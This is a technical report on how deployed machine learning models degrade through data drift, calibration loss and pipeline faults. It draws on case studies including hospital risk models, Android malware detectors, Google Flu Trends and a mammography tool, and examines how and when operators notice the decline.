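# How deployed machine learning systems degrade over time, and whether their operators notice

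## What does it mean for a deployed model to get worse?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers collect past cases for which they know the correct answer, called the label. For example, they might pair skin photographs with later biopsy results, or loan applications with repayment records. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to the labels. The model can then produce an output for a case whose label is not yet known, such as a 12% risk of cancer or a decision to approve a loan.

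*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes how developers usually test a model before release. They split their labelled cases into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, which they use to monitor its progress during training, and a test set, which they hold back until training is over. The score on the test set estimates how well the model will do on new cases. That estimate holds in real use only if the new cases resemble the labelled ones, and Castro and colleagues write that they often do not.

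After release, a model handles new cases every day, and several parties are involved. The provider is the organisation that built the model, the operator is the organisation that runs it in real use, and the users are the people who read its outputs or are affected by them. A hospital that buys a risk score from a medical-records company is an operator with an outside provider, and its doctors and nurses are users. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and operator. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in real use. They consider monitoring necessary because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real ones.

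A model that nobody updates keeps computing the same function. If it gets worse, that function fits the cases it receives less well than before, and explaining how requires describing those cases.

### How the data can change

Write x for the inputs the model receives and y for the label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a case with those inputs and that label, and it splits into two factors:

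p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the mix of cases that arrive, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the model's inputs. Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model is applied to, whether or not it harms performance. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* instead reserves "data drift" for cases where the model underperforms. The neutral definition is more useful for studying detection because many shifts do no harm and some failures produce no detectable shift, as Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) report from practitioners' accounts in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*.

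Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct labels have not changed, but the model was not trained on drawings. A model that had learned p(y|x) perfectly for every input would not suffer from this shift, but real models learn it well only where they had plenty of examples.

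Prevalence shift is a change in how common each answer is. It is easier to see with the joint distribution split the other way, as p(y) p(x|y), because only p(y) changes. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses an outbreak as an example. More people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. A person with a cough is therefore more likely to have the disease than before the outbreak.

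Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that the same input comes to call for a different answer. A model that sorts photographs of clothes into fashionable and unfashionable will go out of date even if it sees the same photographs every year. A graver case appears in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*: a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 on patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had the vaccine. (That article files the case under "data shift", which gives some idea of how loosely the field uses these names.)

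*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that p(y|x) can change under a pure prevalence shift as well as under concept drift, as it does for the cough. Under a pure prevalence shift, though, sick people still look the way sick people looked in the training data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) explains why this matters in practice. Old knowledge about a disease's symptoms still applies if the disease has only become rarer, but a symptom is no longer a guide to the disease if the disease has begun to produce it differently. Real changes may well involve both at once.

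In extreme cases, concept drift leaves no trace in the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case where every cat becomes a dog and every dog becomes a cat overnight, but the pictures stay the same. The model is now wrong every time it used to be right, and no inspection of the pictures could reveal the change.

### Ranking and probability

Whether a model has become worse also depends on which quality one measures. For models that output probabilities, statisticians distinguish discrimination from calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a model that predicts disease, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and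 perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the disease.

Two numbers summarise calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, obtain both by fitting an equation to cases with known labels:

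logit P(y = 1) = α + β · logit(p̂)

The symbol p̂ is the model's prediction, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) maps the range between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The slope β should be 1. If it is lower, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. If it is higher, the predictions vary too little between people. Analysts estimate the intercept α separately, with β fixed at 1. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk on average.

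A model can lose its calibration altogether but keep its discrimination, for example if a fault in the software around it starts dividing every output by ten.

| Group of 100 patients | Patients who have the disease | Predicted risk at release | Predicted risk after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| B | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| C | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| D | 80 | 80% | 8% |

The model still ranks A to D correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81 in both columns because it depends only on ranks. But every probability is now wrong. The model predicts 15 cases among these 400 patients when there are 150, and the intercept has risen from 0 to about 2.9. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more would have treated 300 of these patients before the fault and none after it.

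Less drastic versions occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on data from two million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would slightly prefer NICE Framingham, despite its overestimates.

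### A test that has not changed

Many deployed models end in a plain alarm or no alarm, and three rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, specificity is the share of healthy people whom it leaves alone, and precision is the share of flagged people who are in fact ill. If π is the prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive, then

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

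If 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of them are ill, the test flags 80 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Its precision is 80/170, or about 47%. If the disease becomes rarer and only 2% are ill, the same test flags 16 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and its precision falls to 16/114, or about 14%.

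The test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but a nurse who used to meet roughly one false alarm for every true one now meets six, and has good reason to start ignoring the alarms. The number of alarms has also dropped by a third, from 170 to 114, so someone who only counted alarms would think the ward had become quieter. It seems fairest to say that the model is the same but the service it gives, which is what an operator has to care about, is worse.

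Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks. They trained one network for each task on development data, then changed only the mix of classes in the data representing deployment, up to a ratio of ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the gap between the two mixes. The F1 score, a common summary of precision and sensitivity, differed by as much as 0.46 from its value on the development data, while the AUROC remained reliable. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, one explicitly mentioned recalibration. The experiment covers the simplest form of the problem, because Godau and colleagues drew their rarer cases from the same pool. In a hospital, the cases that remain when a disease recedes may also be milder, which would change sensitivity too.

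### Where decline comes from

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the world around it changes. Spammers write new kinds of messages, or a shop's recommender that did well all winter keeps offering Santa hats in spring. In fertility medicine, European clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them. Van Calster and colleagues cite this as the kind of change that can upset the calibration of models that predict whether treatment will succeed.

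A model can also get worse because of problems in the data and software around it. A supplier might rename a column, a nightly job might fail and leave the model with yesterday's figures, or an engineer might add a faulty filter. The patients or customers behave as before, but the model receives inaccurate data about them. A decline caused by a change to the system itself is a software regression. Leest and colleagues call shifts caused by broken data "unnatural" drift and shifts caused by changes in the outside world "natural" drift.

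A deployed model can also get worse through a feedback loop, in which its outputs change the data on which the operator will later judge or retrain it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in trainers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more likely to repay. A feedback loop can also make a model look better than it is. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a model with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still harm patients, through predictions that help bring about the outcomes they forecast.

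These sources call for different remedies but can trigger the same alert. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop with a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. An alert shows that page visits by younger users have suddenly dropped. If the shop is running a campaign for older shoppers, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's flash sale has drawn younger users away, the model needs retraining. If someone changed the log format and the visits are going uncounted, the data pipeline needs repair.

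### What it takes to notice

Saying that an operator "noticed" a decline treats four steps as one: a signal exists, someone sees it, someone finds the cause, and someone acts. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

A model that gets worse often gives no obvious signal. Ordinary software tends to crash or log an error, but a model with corrupted inputs usually keeps producing outputs in the right format, and the only symptom is more wrong decisions. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such failures as silent. Even when there is a signal, people may not look at it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, one of whom had worked at a medical institution whose laboratory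 system produced wrong results for six months. Anyone could have looked at the results, and eventually a researcher did and thought they made no sense.

Finding the cause of a decline takes separate work. Leest and colleagues held focus groups with 37 practitioners, one of whom recalled spending a busy two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the intake of source data. That participant's team recorded every version of its configuration but did not automatically match those records against sudden changes in the data. Knowing the cause does not guarantee a response either. Owens and colleagues found that hospitals often assign no one to maintain their models, and a participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report thought it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

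Detection lag is the time from the start of a fall in quality to its discovery by the operator. It excludes diagnosis and repair, but includes any time when customers or patients know of the problem and the operator does not. For the laboratory system it was about six months. In the focus groups, one team recalled that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data for "a few months" before anyone realised. Both figures are recollections, and both come from failures that somebody eventually found. Failures that nobody finds have no known lag, so a collection of known lags will make operators look quicker than they are.

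One reason for long detection lags is label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. A user may correct a spam filter within minutes by moving a message out of the junk folder. If a model predicts cardiovascular risk over ten years, nobody can confirm that a patient stayed healthy for that period until it has ended. Checking predictions against labels cannot reveal a drop in performance until labels arrive for the affected predictions, so the detection lag of any such check is at least as long as the label delay. Operators can get earlier warning only from signals that need no labels, such as a jump in missing inputs.

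Some labels never arrive because the operator acted on the prediction. If staff intervene early with a patient the model predicts will be readmitted to hospital, and the patient stays well, no one can tell whether the model was wrong or the intervention worked. Some teams in the focus groups do not act on the model's predictions for a small share of cases, to see what happens. Others said they could not do this because regulation or the risk of loss prevented them from withholding the intervention.

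## How often do models decay, and how fast?

The widely repeated claim that 91% of machine learning models get worse with time is much broader than the finding behind it. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) got the 91% figure from a simulation in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*.

Vela and colleagues took 32 datasets of dated records from four fields: flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day closing prices of 11 shares, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four standard kinds of model on each dataset (a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network), giving 128 model-dataset pairs. Each model had to predict well at the start, accounting for roughly 70 to 90% of the variation in the quantity it predicted. They left out any dataset in which that quantity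 changed abruptly, because they wanted to see whether models fail when nothing in the data would alarm anyone.

To age a model, they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested it on data from dT days later. They repeated this 20,000 times for each pair, with different dates and ages, and recorded the relative error:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its MSE has doubled.

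In some model-dataset pairs, the error rose gradually, no faster than linearly. In others, the model stayed accurate for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year before it failed, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. In a third group, the median error barely changed but the spread widened, as the worse predictions got much worse while the better ones stayed good. A team that tracked only the median would have missed this. Some errors also rose and fell over the year, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the data showed no visible seasonal pattern.

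Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs, but they don't say how much the error had to rise to count. None of the models was in real use, and all of them predicted numbers rather than classes. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or shares, so they hardly amount to 26 independent trials. The models were also never updated, whereas many operators update theirs. Estimating the proportion of deployed models that decay would require a sample of deployed models.

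Companies that sell monitoring software have been less careful. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) makes the general claim in its title, but its text describes an experiment. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* attributes the general claim to the study.

Vela and colleagues also argue that this "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from drift, caused by the models rather than the data. That seems to go too far, because the expected error of an unchanged model can rise only if the cases it handles change. Their results do support the view that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unaffected, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to the damage.

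### Four hospital systems over two years

Evidence from systems in real use is much scarcer. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four of them in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within a day, and System B predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics from laboratory results, and System D used features of CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds during that time.

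| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Calibration slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

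All four got worse. System A's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78, which is a loss of about an eighth of its margin above chance (0.5). The calibration slope, which should be 1, changed more visibly. At a slope of 0.71, if the model predicts that one patient's odds of intensive care are ten times another's, the true ratio is only about five.

In Systems A and B, calibration also worsened first. Their AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, too little to distinguish from chance variation, while their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen no clear sign of decay in that time. System D is a partial exception, with the largest fall in AUROC of the four and the smallest fall in slope. Ranking can evidently worsen more than calibration when the inputs come from scanners whose protocols change.

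*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* provides a small independent example of good ranking with poor calibration. On 152 later patients, its model had an AUROC of 0.88 but a calibration slope of only 0.58, although neither the patients' characteristics nor the frequency of the outcome had changed significantly. A slope that low can also come from overfitting, in which case the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

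Kopanitsa then looked for records that changed along with the calibration slope. These included patient data and telemetry, the routine technical records of a running system, such as the share of inputs missing at prediction time and the delay before data arrived. On a common scale, where a more negative number means a stronger link with falling calibration, the figures for missing inputs ranged from −0.42 (System A) to −0.21 (System D). Data delay was at −0.35 in System A but only −0.08 in System C, where there may be no link. Changes in which inputs were available had the strongest link in System D, at −0.37. Shifts in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, none distinguishable from zero. Changes in how common the outcome was fell in between, with a modest link in Systems A and B.

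In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and parts of the record that staff had not yet filled in. A hospital can count these gaps as soon as the model makes a prediction, whereas labels took one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C. Kopanitsa reports that the telemetry changed before the calibration or at the same time, but does not report how much earlier.

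Kopanitsa's study is one of the few to link telemetry to decay in unchanged systems, and it needs replicating before anyone relies on its numbers. It has one author and covers one organisation, and outsiders can't check the systems because they are anonymous. Each system has about two dozen monthly data points. Missing inputs rose and calibration fell over that period, and any two quantities with steady trends will look related. The pooled analysis includes a term for time, and the telemetry findings held when each system in turn was left out, but Kopanitsa presents them as associations, not causes. The study also excluded systems that their operators frequently retrained or adjusted, so its four cases show what happens to models that people use but leave alone.

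### Malware, forum posts and students

Malware detection is a harsher setting, because the people who write malicious software keep changing it to escape detection. For years the published results gave little sign of trouble. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, noted F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detectors of malicious Android apps and argued that the way researchers tested them had inflated the results. (F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and recall is another name for sensitivity.)

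The main cause was the order of the data. In cross-validation, researchers split their data at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate. Malicious apps come in families of close variants, so a random split nearly always puts some members of each family into the training data. A deployed detector has to classify apps from families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

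Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on 259,230 apps. They trained two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. One was Drebin, a linear model that uses features such as an app's permissions, and the other was DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same inputs. To sum up four years in one number, they took the area under the curve of monthly scores:

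AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (F1ₖ + F1ₖ₊₁)/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Kan and colleagues tested two malware detectors, Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin. Cross-validation gave Drebin 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84, but testing in time order over 48 months gave 0.50 and 0.49, which are close to the average monthly F1. Drebin scored 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. DeepDrebin did better than Drebin in the second year but no better overall. The share of malware was kept between 8 and 12% every month, so a large change in that share cannot explain the fall.

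The pace of decay differs a good deal even among kinds of malware. A detector for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97, although that test lasted only ten weeks. Results also differ between tests of the same detector. In *MalFlows* (2025), Drebin and three other detectors dropped below 0.9 on every metric only after five years, and the paper recommends retraining after four years of use. The accuracy of another detector, CL-Malware, on apps from 2021 was 61.50% in *Moirae* (2026) and 71.43% in *MARD* (2026). It would therefore be unwise to quote a decay rate for "malware detection" without naming the apps tested. There is no doubt that detectors do decay, however, and *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark spanning 12 years, also finds that they become less robust in the long run.

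*Moirae* and *MARD* both propose detectors made of cooperating AI agents, which examine an app without training on older malware, and report much steadier results. *Moirae*'s accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92% from 2017 to 2021, though its recall fell to about 77% in the last year. It's hard to tell from this how such a detector would age, because its language models may have been trained on text written after 2021, which could include information about the malware in the test. Testing it on malware from the next few years would give better evidence.

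Models can decay quickly even without an adversary. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier trained to predict engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. That is worse than guessing, meaning that by then it ranked low-engagement questions above high-engagement ones more often than not.

A model's performance can also drop steeply after release for reasons that have little to do with its age. *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success* (Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov, 2025) examines a service at Siberian Federal University that warns staff which students are likely to fail a course. One of the service's models uses students' clicks and grades on the university's online learning platform. That model's recall for autumn semesters was 0.99 in cross-validation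 on 2022 data but 0.58 in autumn 2023, when it missed more than four in ten of the students it was supposed to find.

In autumn 2024, however, recall went back up to 0.69. A model that was simply ageing should have been worse in its second year than in its first. Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental details of its training data, and that the 0.99 was never a realistic estimate. Their testing method may have inflated that figure. The service makes a new forecast every week, so the same student probably appears in the data many times, and a random split would let the model train on a student in one week and be tested on the same student in another. The online data also changed, because teachers redesign their courses and departments move online at different speeds, and the study does not show how much each cause contributed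 to the drop.

The same service has a second model, which uses facts that change more slowly, such as age, type of funding and past grades. Its performance declined only slightly between 2022 and 2024. It did worse every autumn, mainly because first-year students arrive without university grades, and recovered every spring once they had some.

### Models that barely changed

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports a result similar to that of the second model. It applied a score built on 2015 survey answers, unchanged, to the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, and the calibration slope between 0.993 and 1.013. Only the average level of risk shifted. There were 17.5% fewer attempts than the score predicted in 2017, about 2% more in 2021, and about 10% fewer in 2023. The largest error came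 just two years after the score was built, so the error did not grow steadily with age.

*Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* reports that a model in Catalonia had a C-statistic (a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time) of 0.747 on patients from 2010 to 2015 and 0.741 on patients from 2016 to 2019, even though diagnostic practice had been changing. Vela and colleagues also found stable cases, in which models of patient traffic and weather kept almost the same error for several years, despite a downward drift in the patient data and strong seasonal changes in the weather.

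These results deserve as much weight as the failures, but a model that holds up on surveys and records may well prove fragile in a hospital. The suicide and bipolar models were tested on such data, where no one was acting on their predictions and no data feed could break. Kopanitsa's systems needed vital signs and laboratory results to reach the model in time, and their problems arose in that delivery.

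*AI Gone Astray* (2022) built replicas of commercial sepsis models from hospital records and found that some degraded, with the worst falling from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found few studies that followed a model for more than 12 months. One that followed patients for about three years reported stable calibration slopes, but the review describes a decline in calibration over 12 to 36 months as apparently common. There are too few long studies to estimate reliably how common it is. A model may also become much worse for one group of people while its average performance stays stable, a problem that *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses.

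Models may last longer when their inputs change slowly. Past grades and standard survey questions keep the same meaning for years, while the meaning of clicks on a learning platform, forum posts and malicious code changes sooner.

### Has the model aged, or has the task become harder?

Accuracy can also fall because later cases are harder for any model, even a newly trained one. On the Windows malware data used by Kan and colleagues, the detector's scores dropped at the start of 2018, but the people who assembled the data had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 portion. Part of the drop therefore reflects harder test cases, not an ageing detector.

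Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose to separate the two by comparing the old model with a fresh one on the same data. Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy of a model trained on data from time t and tested on data from time τ. Their Temporal Transfer Ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

capped at 1. If an old model gets 72% of this year's cases right and a model trained on this year's data gets 80%, the ratio is 0.9. The old model has lost a tenth of what was achievable, whatever its accuracy was when it was new. The Temporal Adaptation Score applies the same idea to several future periods at once, dividing the old model's average accuracy by the average accuracy of the fresh models.

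One test used portraits from American high-school yearbooks from 1930 to 2013, which a model had to label as male or female. Around 1970, one method scored about 99% on photographs from its own year and 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90%, meaning it was about 90% as accurate on the later photographs as fresh models, which must therefore have averaged about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from the later photographs being harder to label and 9 from the model's age.

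Two further metrics measure how long a model lasts. The Stability Horizon is the greatest number of periods ahead at which the ratio still reaches a chosen threshold δ. For a model that sorted satellite images by land use it averaged 5.1 years, but with δ set at 0.6, so that a model could lose 40% of the achievable accuracy and still count as stable. The Drift Horizon adds up the yearly departures from the model's original accuracy, ignoring small ones, and records when the total passes a limit:

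S₀ = 0, Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

This second metric is less convincing. Because it uses raw accuracy, it counts harder data as drift, and because it takes an absolute value, it counts improvements too. Iovine and colleagues found a Drift Horizon of about six years for most methods and read it as a common limit. But their test looked only six years ahead, and they entered a 7 whenever the limit had not been reached, as in eight of the ten cases they list for one method. The shared six-year figure may reflect little more than the length of the test.

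Other papers also compare an aging model with a fresh one. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares clinical models with a "newborn" model from the same calendar year. By that standard, a model trained on a single year of data had lost 11.5% after two years, while the paper's own method, which prepares a model for future drift, had lost 2.64%. A third method lost 1.77% over eight years, but it also had the lowest worst-year AUROC, 0.731, so a small loss can mean that the model was never very good.

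*Drift Happens* (2026) trains models up to many different dates and averages their scores for each gap between training and testing, so that one unusually difficult year does not distort the results. Vela and colleagues' random starting dates have a similar effect. However, averaging does not help if the data get steadily harder to predict, because the longest gaps always end in the latest periods. Vela and colleagues' share-price data may be an example. If a price doubles and the forecast is wrong by the same percentage as before, the squared error is four times as large, which would look like rapid ageing unless the prices were rescaled. Neither Vela and colleagues nor Kopanitsa compared the old models with fresh ones, so neither study shows how much of the decline a new model would have avoided.

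### What retraining recovers

Retraining helps Android malware detectors a good deal. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin and DeepDrebin every month on all the apps seen so far, the four-year average rose from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for DeepDrebin. The test apps and months were the same as before, so most of the earlier shortfall came from the age of the models, not from harder data.

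Monthly retraining used 201,490 labels over four years, or about 140 a day, but Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 apps a day by hand. An approach called active learning reduces the labeling by selecting only the apps whose classifications are least certain.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
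| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought nearly half of the possible gain, and labelling 25% brought about 90%. However, *CITADEL* (2025) argues that most methods for adapting to drift assume a steady supply of labels, and that such a supply is impractical given how much Android malware there is.

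The benefit of retraining also fades. The researchers retrained the forum classifier every quarter, and it performed better throughout than the version they trained only once. But its performance rose sharply with each update, which means it had been declining in between, so the retraining interval matters as much as the decision to retrain.

Choosing data for retraining is hard because including old data teaches the model patterns that no longer hold, while excluding it may make the model lose patterns it still needs. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) warns that a detector retrained only on new apps often becomes worse at classifying earlier ones. In Vela and colleagues' weather data, a neural network trained on the last three months made larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. Vela and colleagues also point out that automatic retraining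 can go wrong in unintended ways, which is why high-risk fields such as healthcare have tended to avoid it.

Retraining achieves little when a model's age is not the main problem. Kustitskaya and colleagues retrained their stable model on newer records, and it improved only slightly whether they used all past years or just the latest one. For the model that had dropped to 0.58, they trained again on the 2022 data with more cautious settings and removed the inputs whose usefulness had changed most. Recall improved noticeably, but the model was still only slightly better than the simple one based on past grades.

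Retraining would not fix much of what Kopanitsa observed either. A new model could learn to rely less on laboratory results that arrive late, but it would still have to predict without them.

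## How can a model fail when nobody has changed it?

The four hospital systems Kopanitsa describes got worse although nobody changed them, but the organisation that ran them is anonymous, so outsiders cannot trace how each one went wrong. They can do so for three better-known systems that failed. Google Flu Trends estimated flu from web searches, a program called Mia looks for cancer in breast X-rays, and the Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis.

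### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, usually about two weeks late. Google built Flu Trends to estimate the same share without that delay, using people's Google searches.

To build Flu Trends, Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for the 45 whose past popularity best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by accident. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, rise and fall with the flu because both have a winter season. The engineers removed terms like that by hand, but the model's estimates still depended too much on the time of year. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) described the original version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". In 2009 the H1N1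 strain caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it completely.

Google revised the model in 2009 and then left it unchanged until October 2013. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was estimating more than double the share of doctor visits for flu that the CDC reported. According to Lazer, its estimate was 130% too high at that winter's peak, so a true share of 4% would have appeared as about 9%. Flu Trends had already overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and it was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

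Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's own search engine had contributed to the model's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up a cough might then see flu mentioned and search for that too. Flu searches could therefore rise without any more flu, so that the same number of searches corresponded to less illness, which is concept drift as this report uses the term. The usual explanation was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought this might have contributed, but a scare in one winter cannot explain two years of errors, and the model had coped with earlier scares.

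The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, as they would if Google's suggestions were prompting those searches. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so nobody outside the company could rerun it without the affected ones. Flu Trends certainly took its inputs from a product that other Google engineers were constantly changing. The company's search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

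The label delay was only two weeks, so it is harder to explain why the error lasted. The mistakes followed an obvious pattern, in which an overestimate one week made an overestimate the next week likely. Lazer and colleagues showed that a forecast based only on old CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. When they combined the two and included Flu Trends' own recent errors as an input, the average error fell to 0.232. The searches therefore did carry useful information, and Google could have made the service much more accurate by correcting it with each new CDC release.

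The Flu Trends estimates and the official figures were both public, so anyone could have compared them. Perhaps few people felt the need, because the appeal of Flu Trends was that its estimates came out first, and by the time the official figures arrived there was a newer estimate. A short label delay makes early detection possible, but someone still has to compare the figures and treat a run of errors in the same direction as a fault.

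Google Flu Trends began overestimating flu in August 2011, and *Nature* reported the errors about 18 months later. Google may have noticed them sooner. It reworked the model in October 2013, but the same researchers titled their evaluation of the following season "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick". Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### An upgrade to the X-ray machines

Flu Trends and the search engine belonged to the same company, but in hospitals, the equipment that produces the data and the model that analyzes it often come from different companies.

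Mia, made by the British company Kheiron, gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on 55,916 stored screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. The women had already received their results from human readers, so Mia's mistakes affected nobody.

At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Nobody had evaluated Mia on that model of X-ray machine before, so the poor fit was there from the start and was not caused by ageing. Kheiron used some of the local cases to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938.

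The researchers plotted the recall rate over time at the new threshold and found that it had jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the jumps and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, but the jumps coincided with an upgrade to the machines' software. The researchers found this explanation in the headers of the image files, which record how a machine took each picture.

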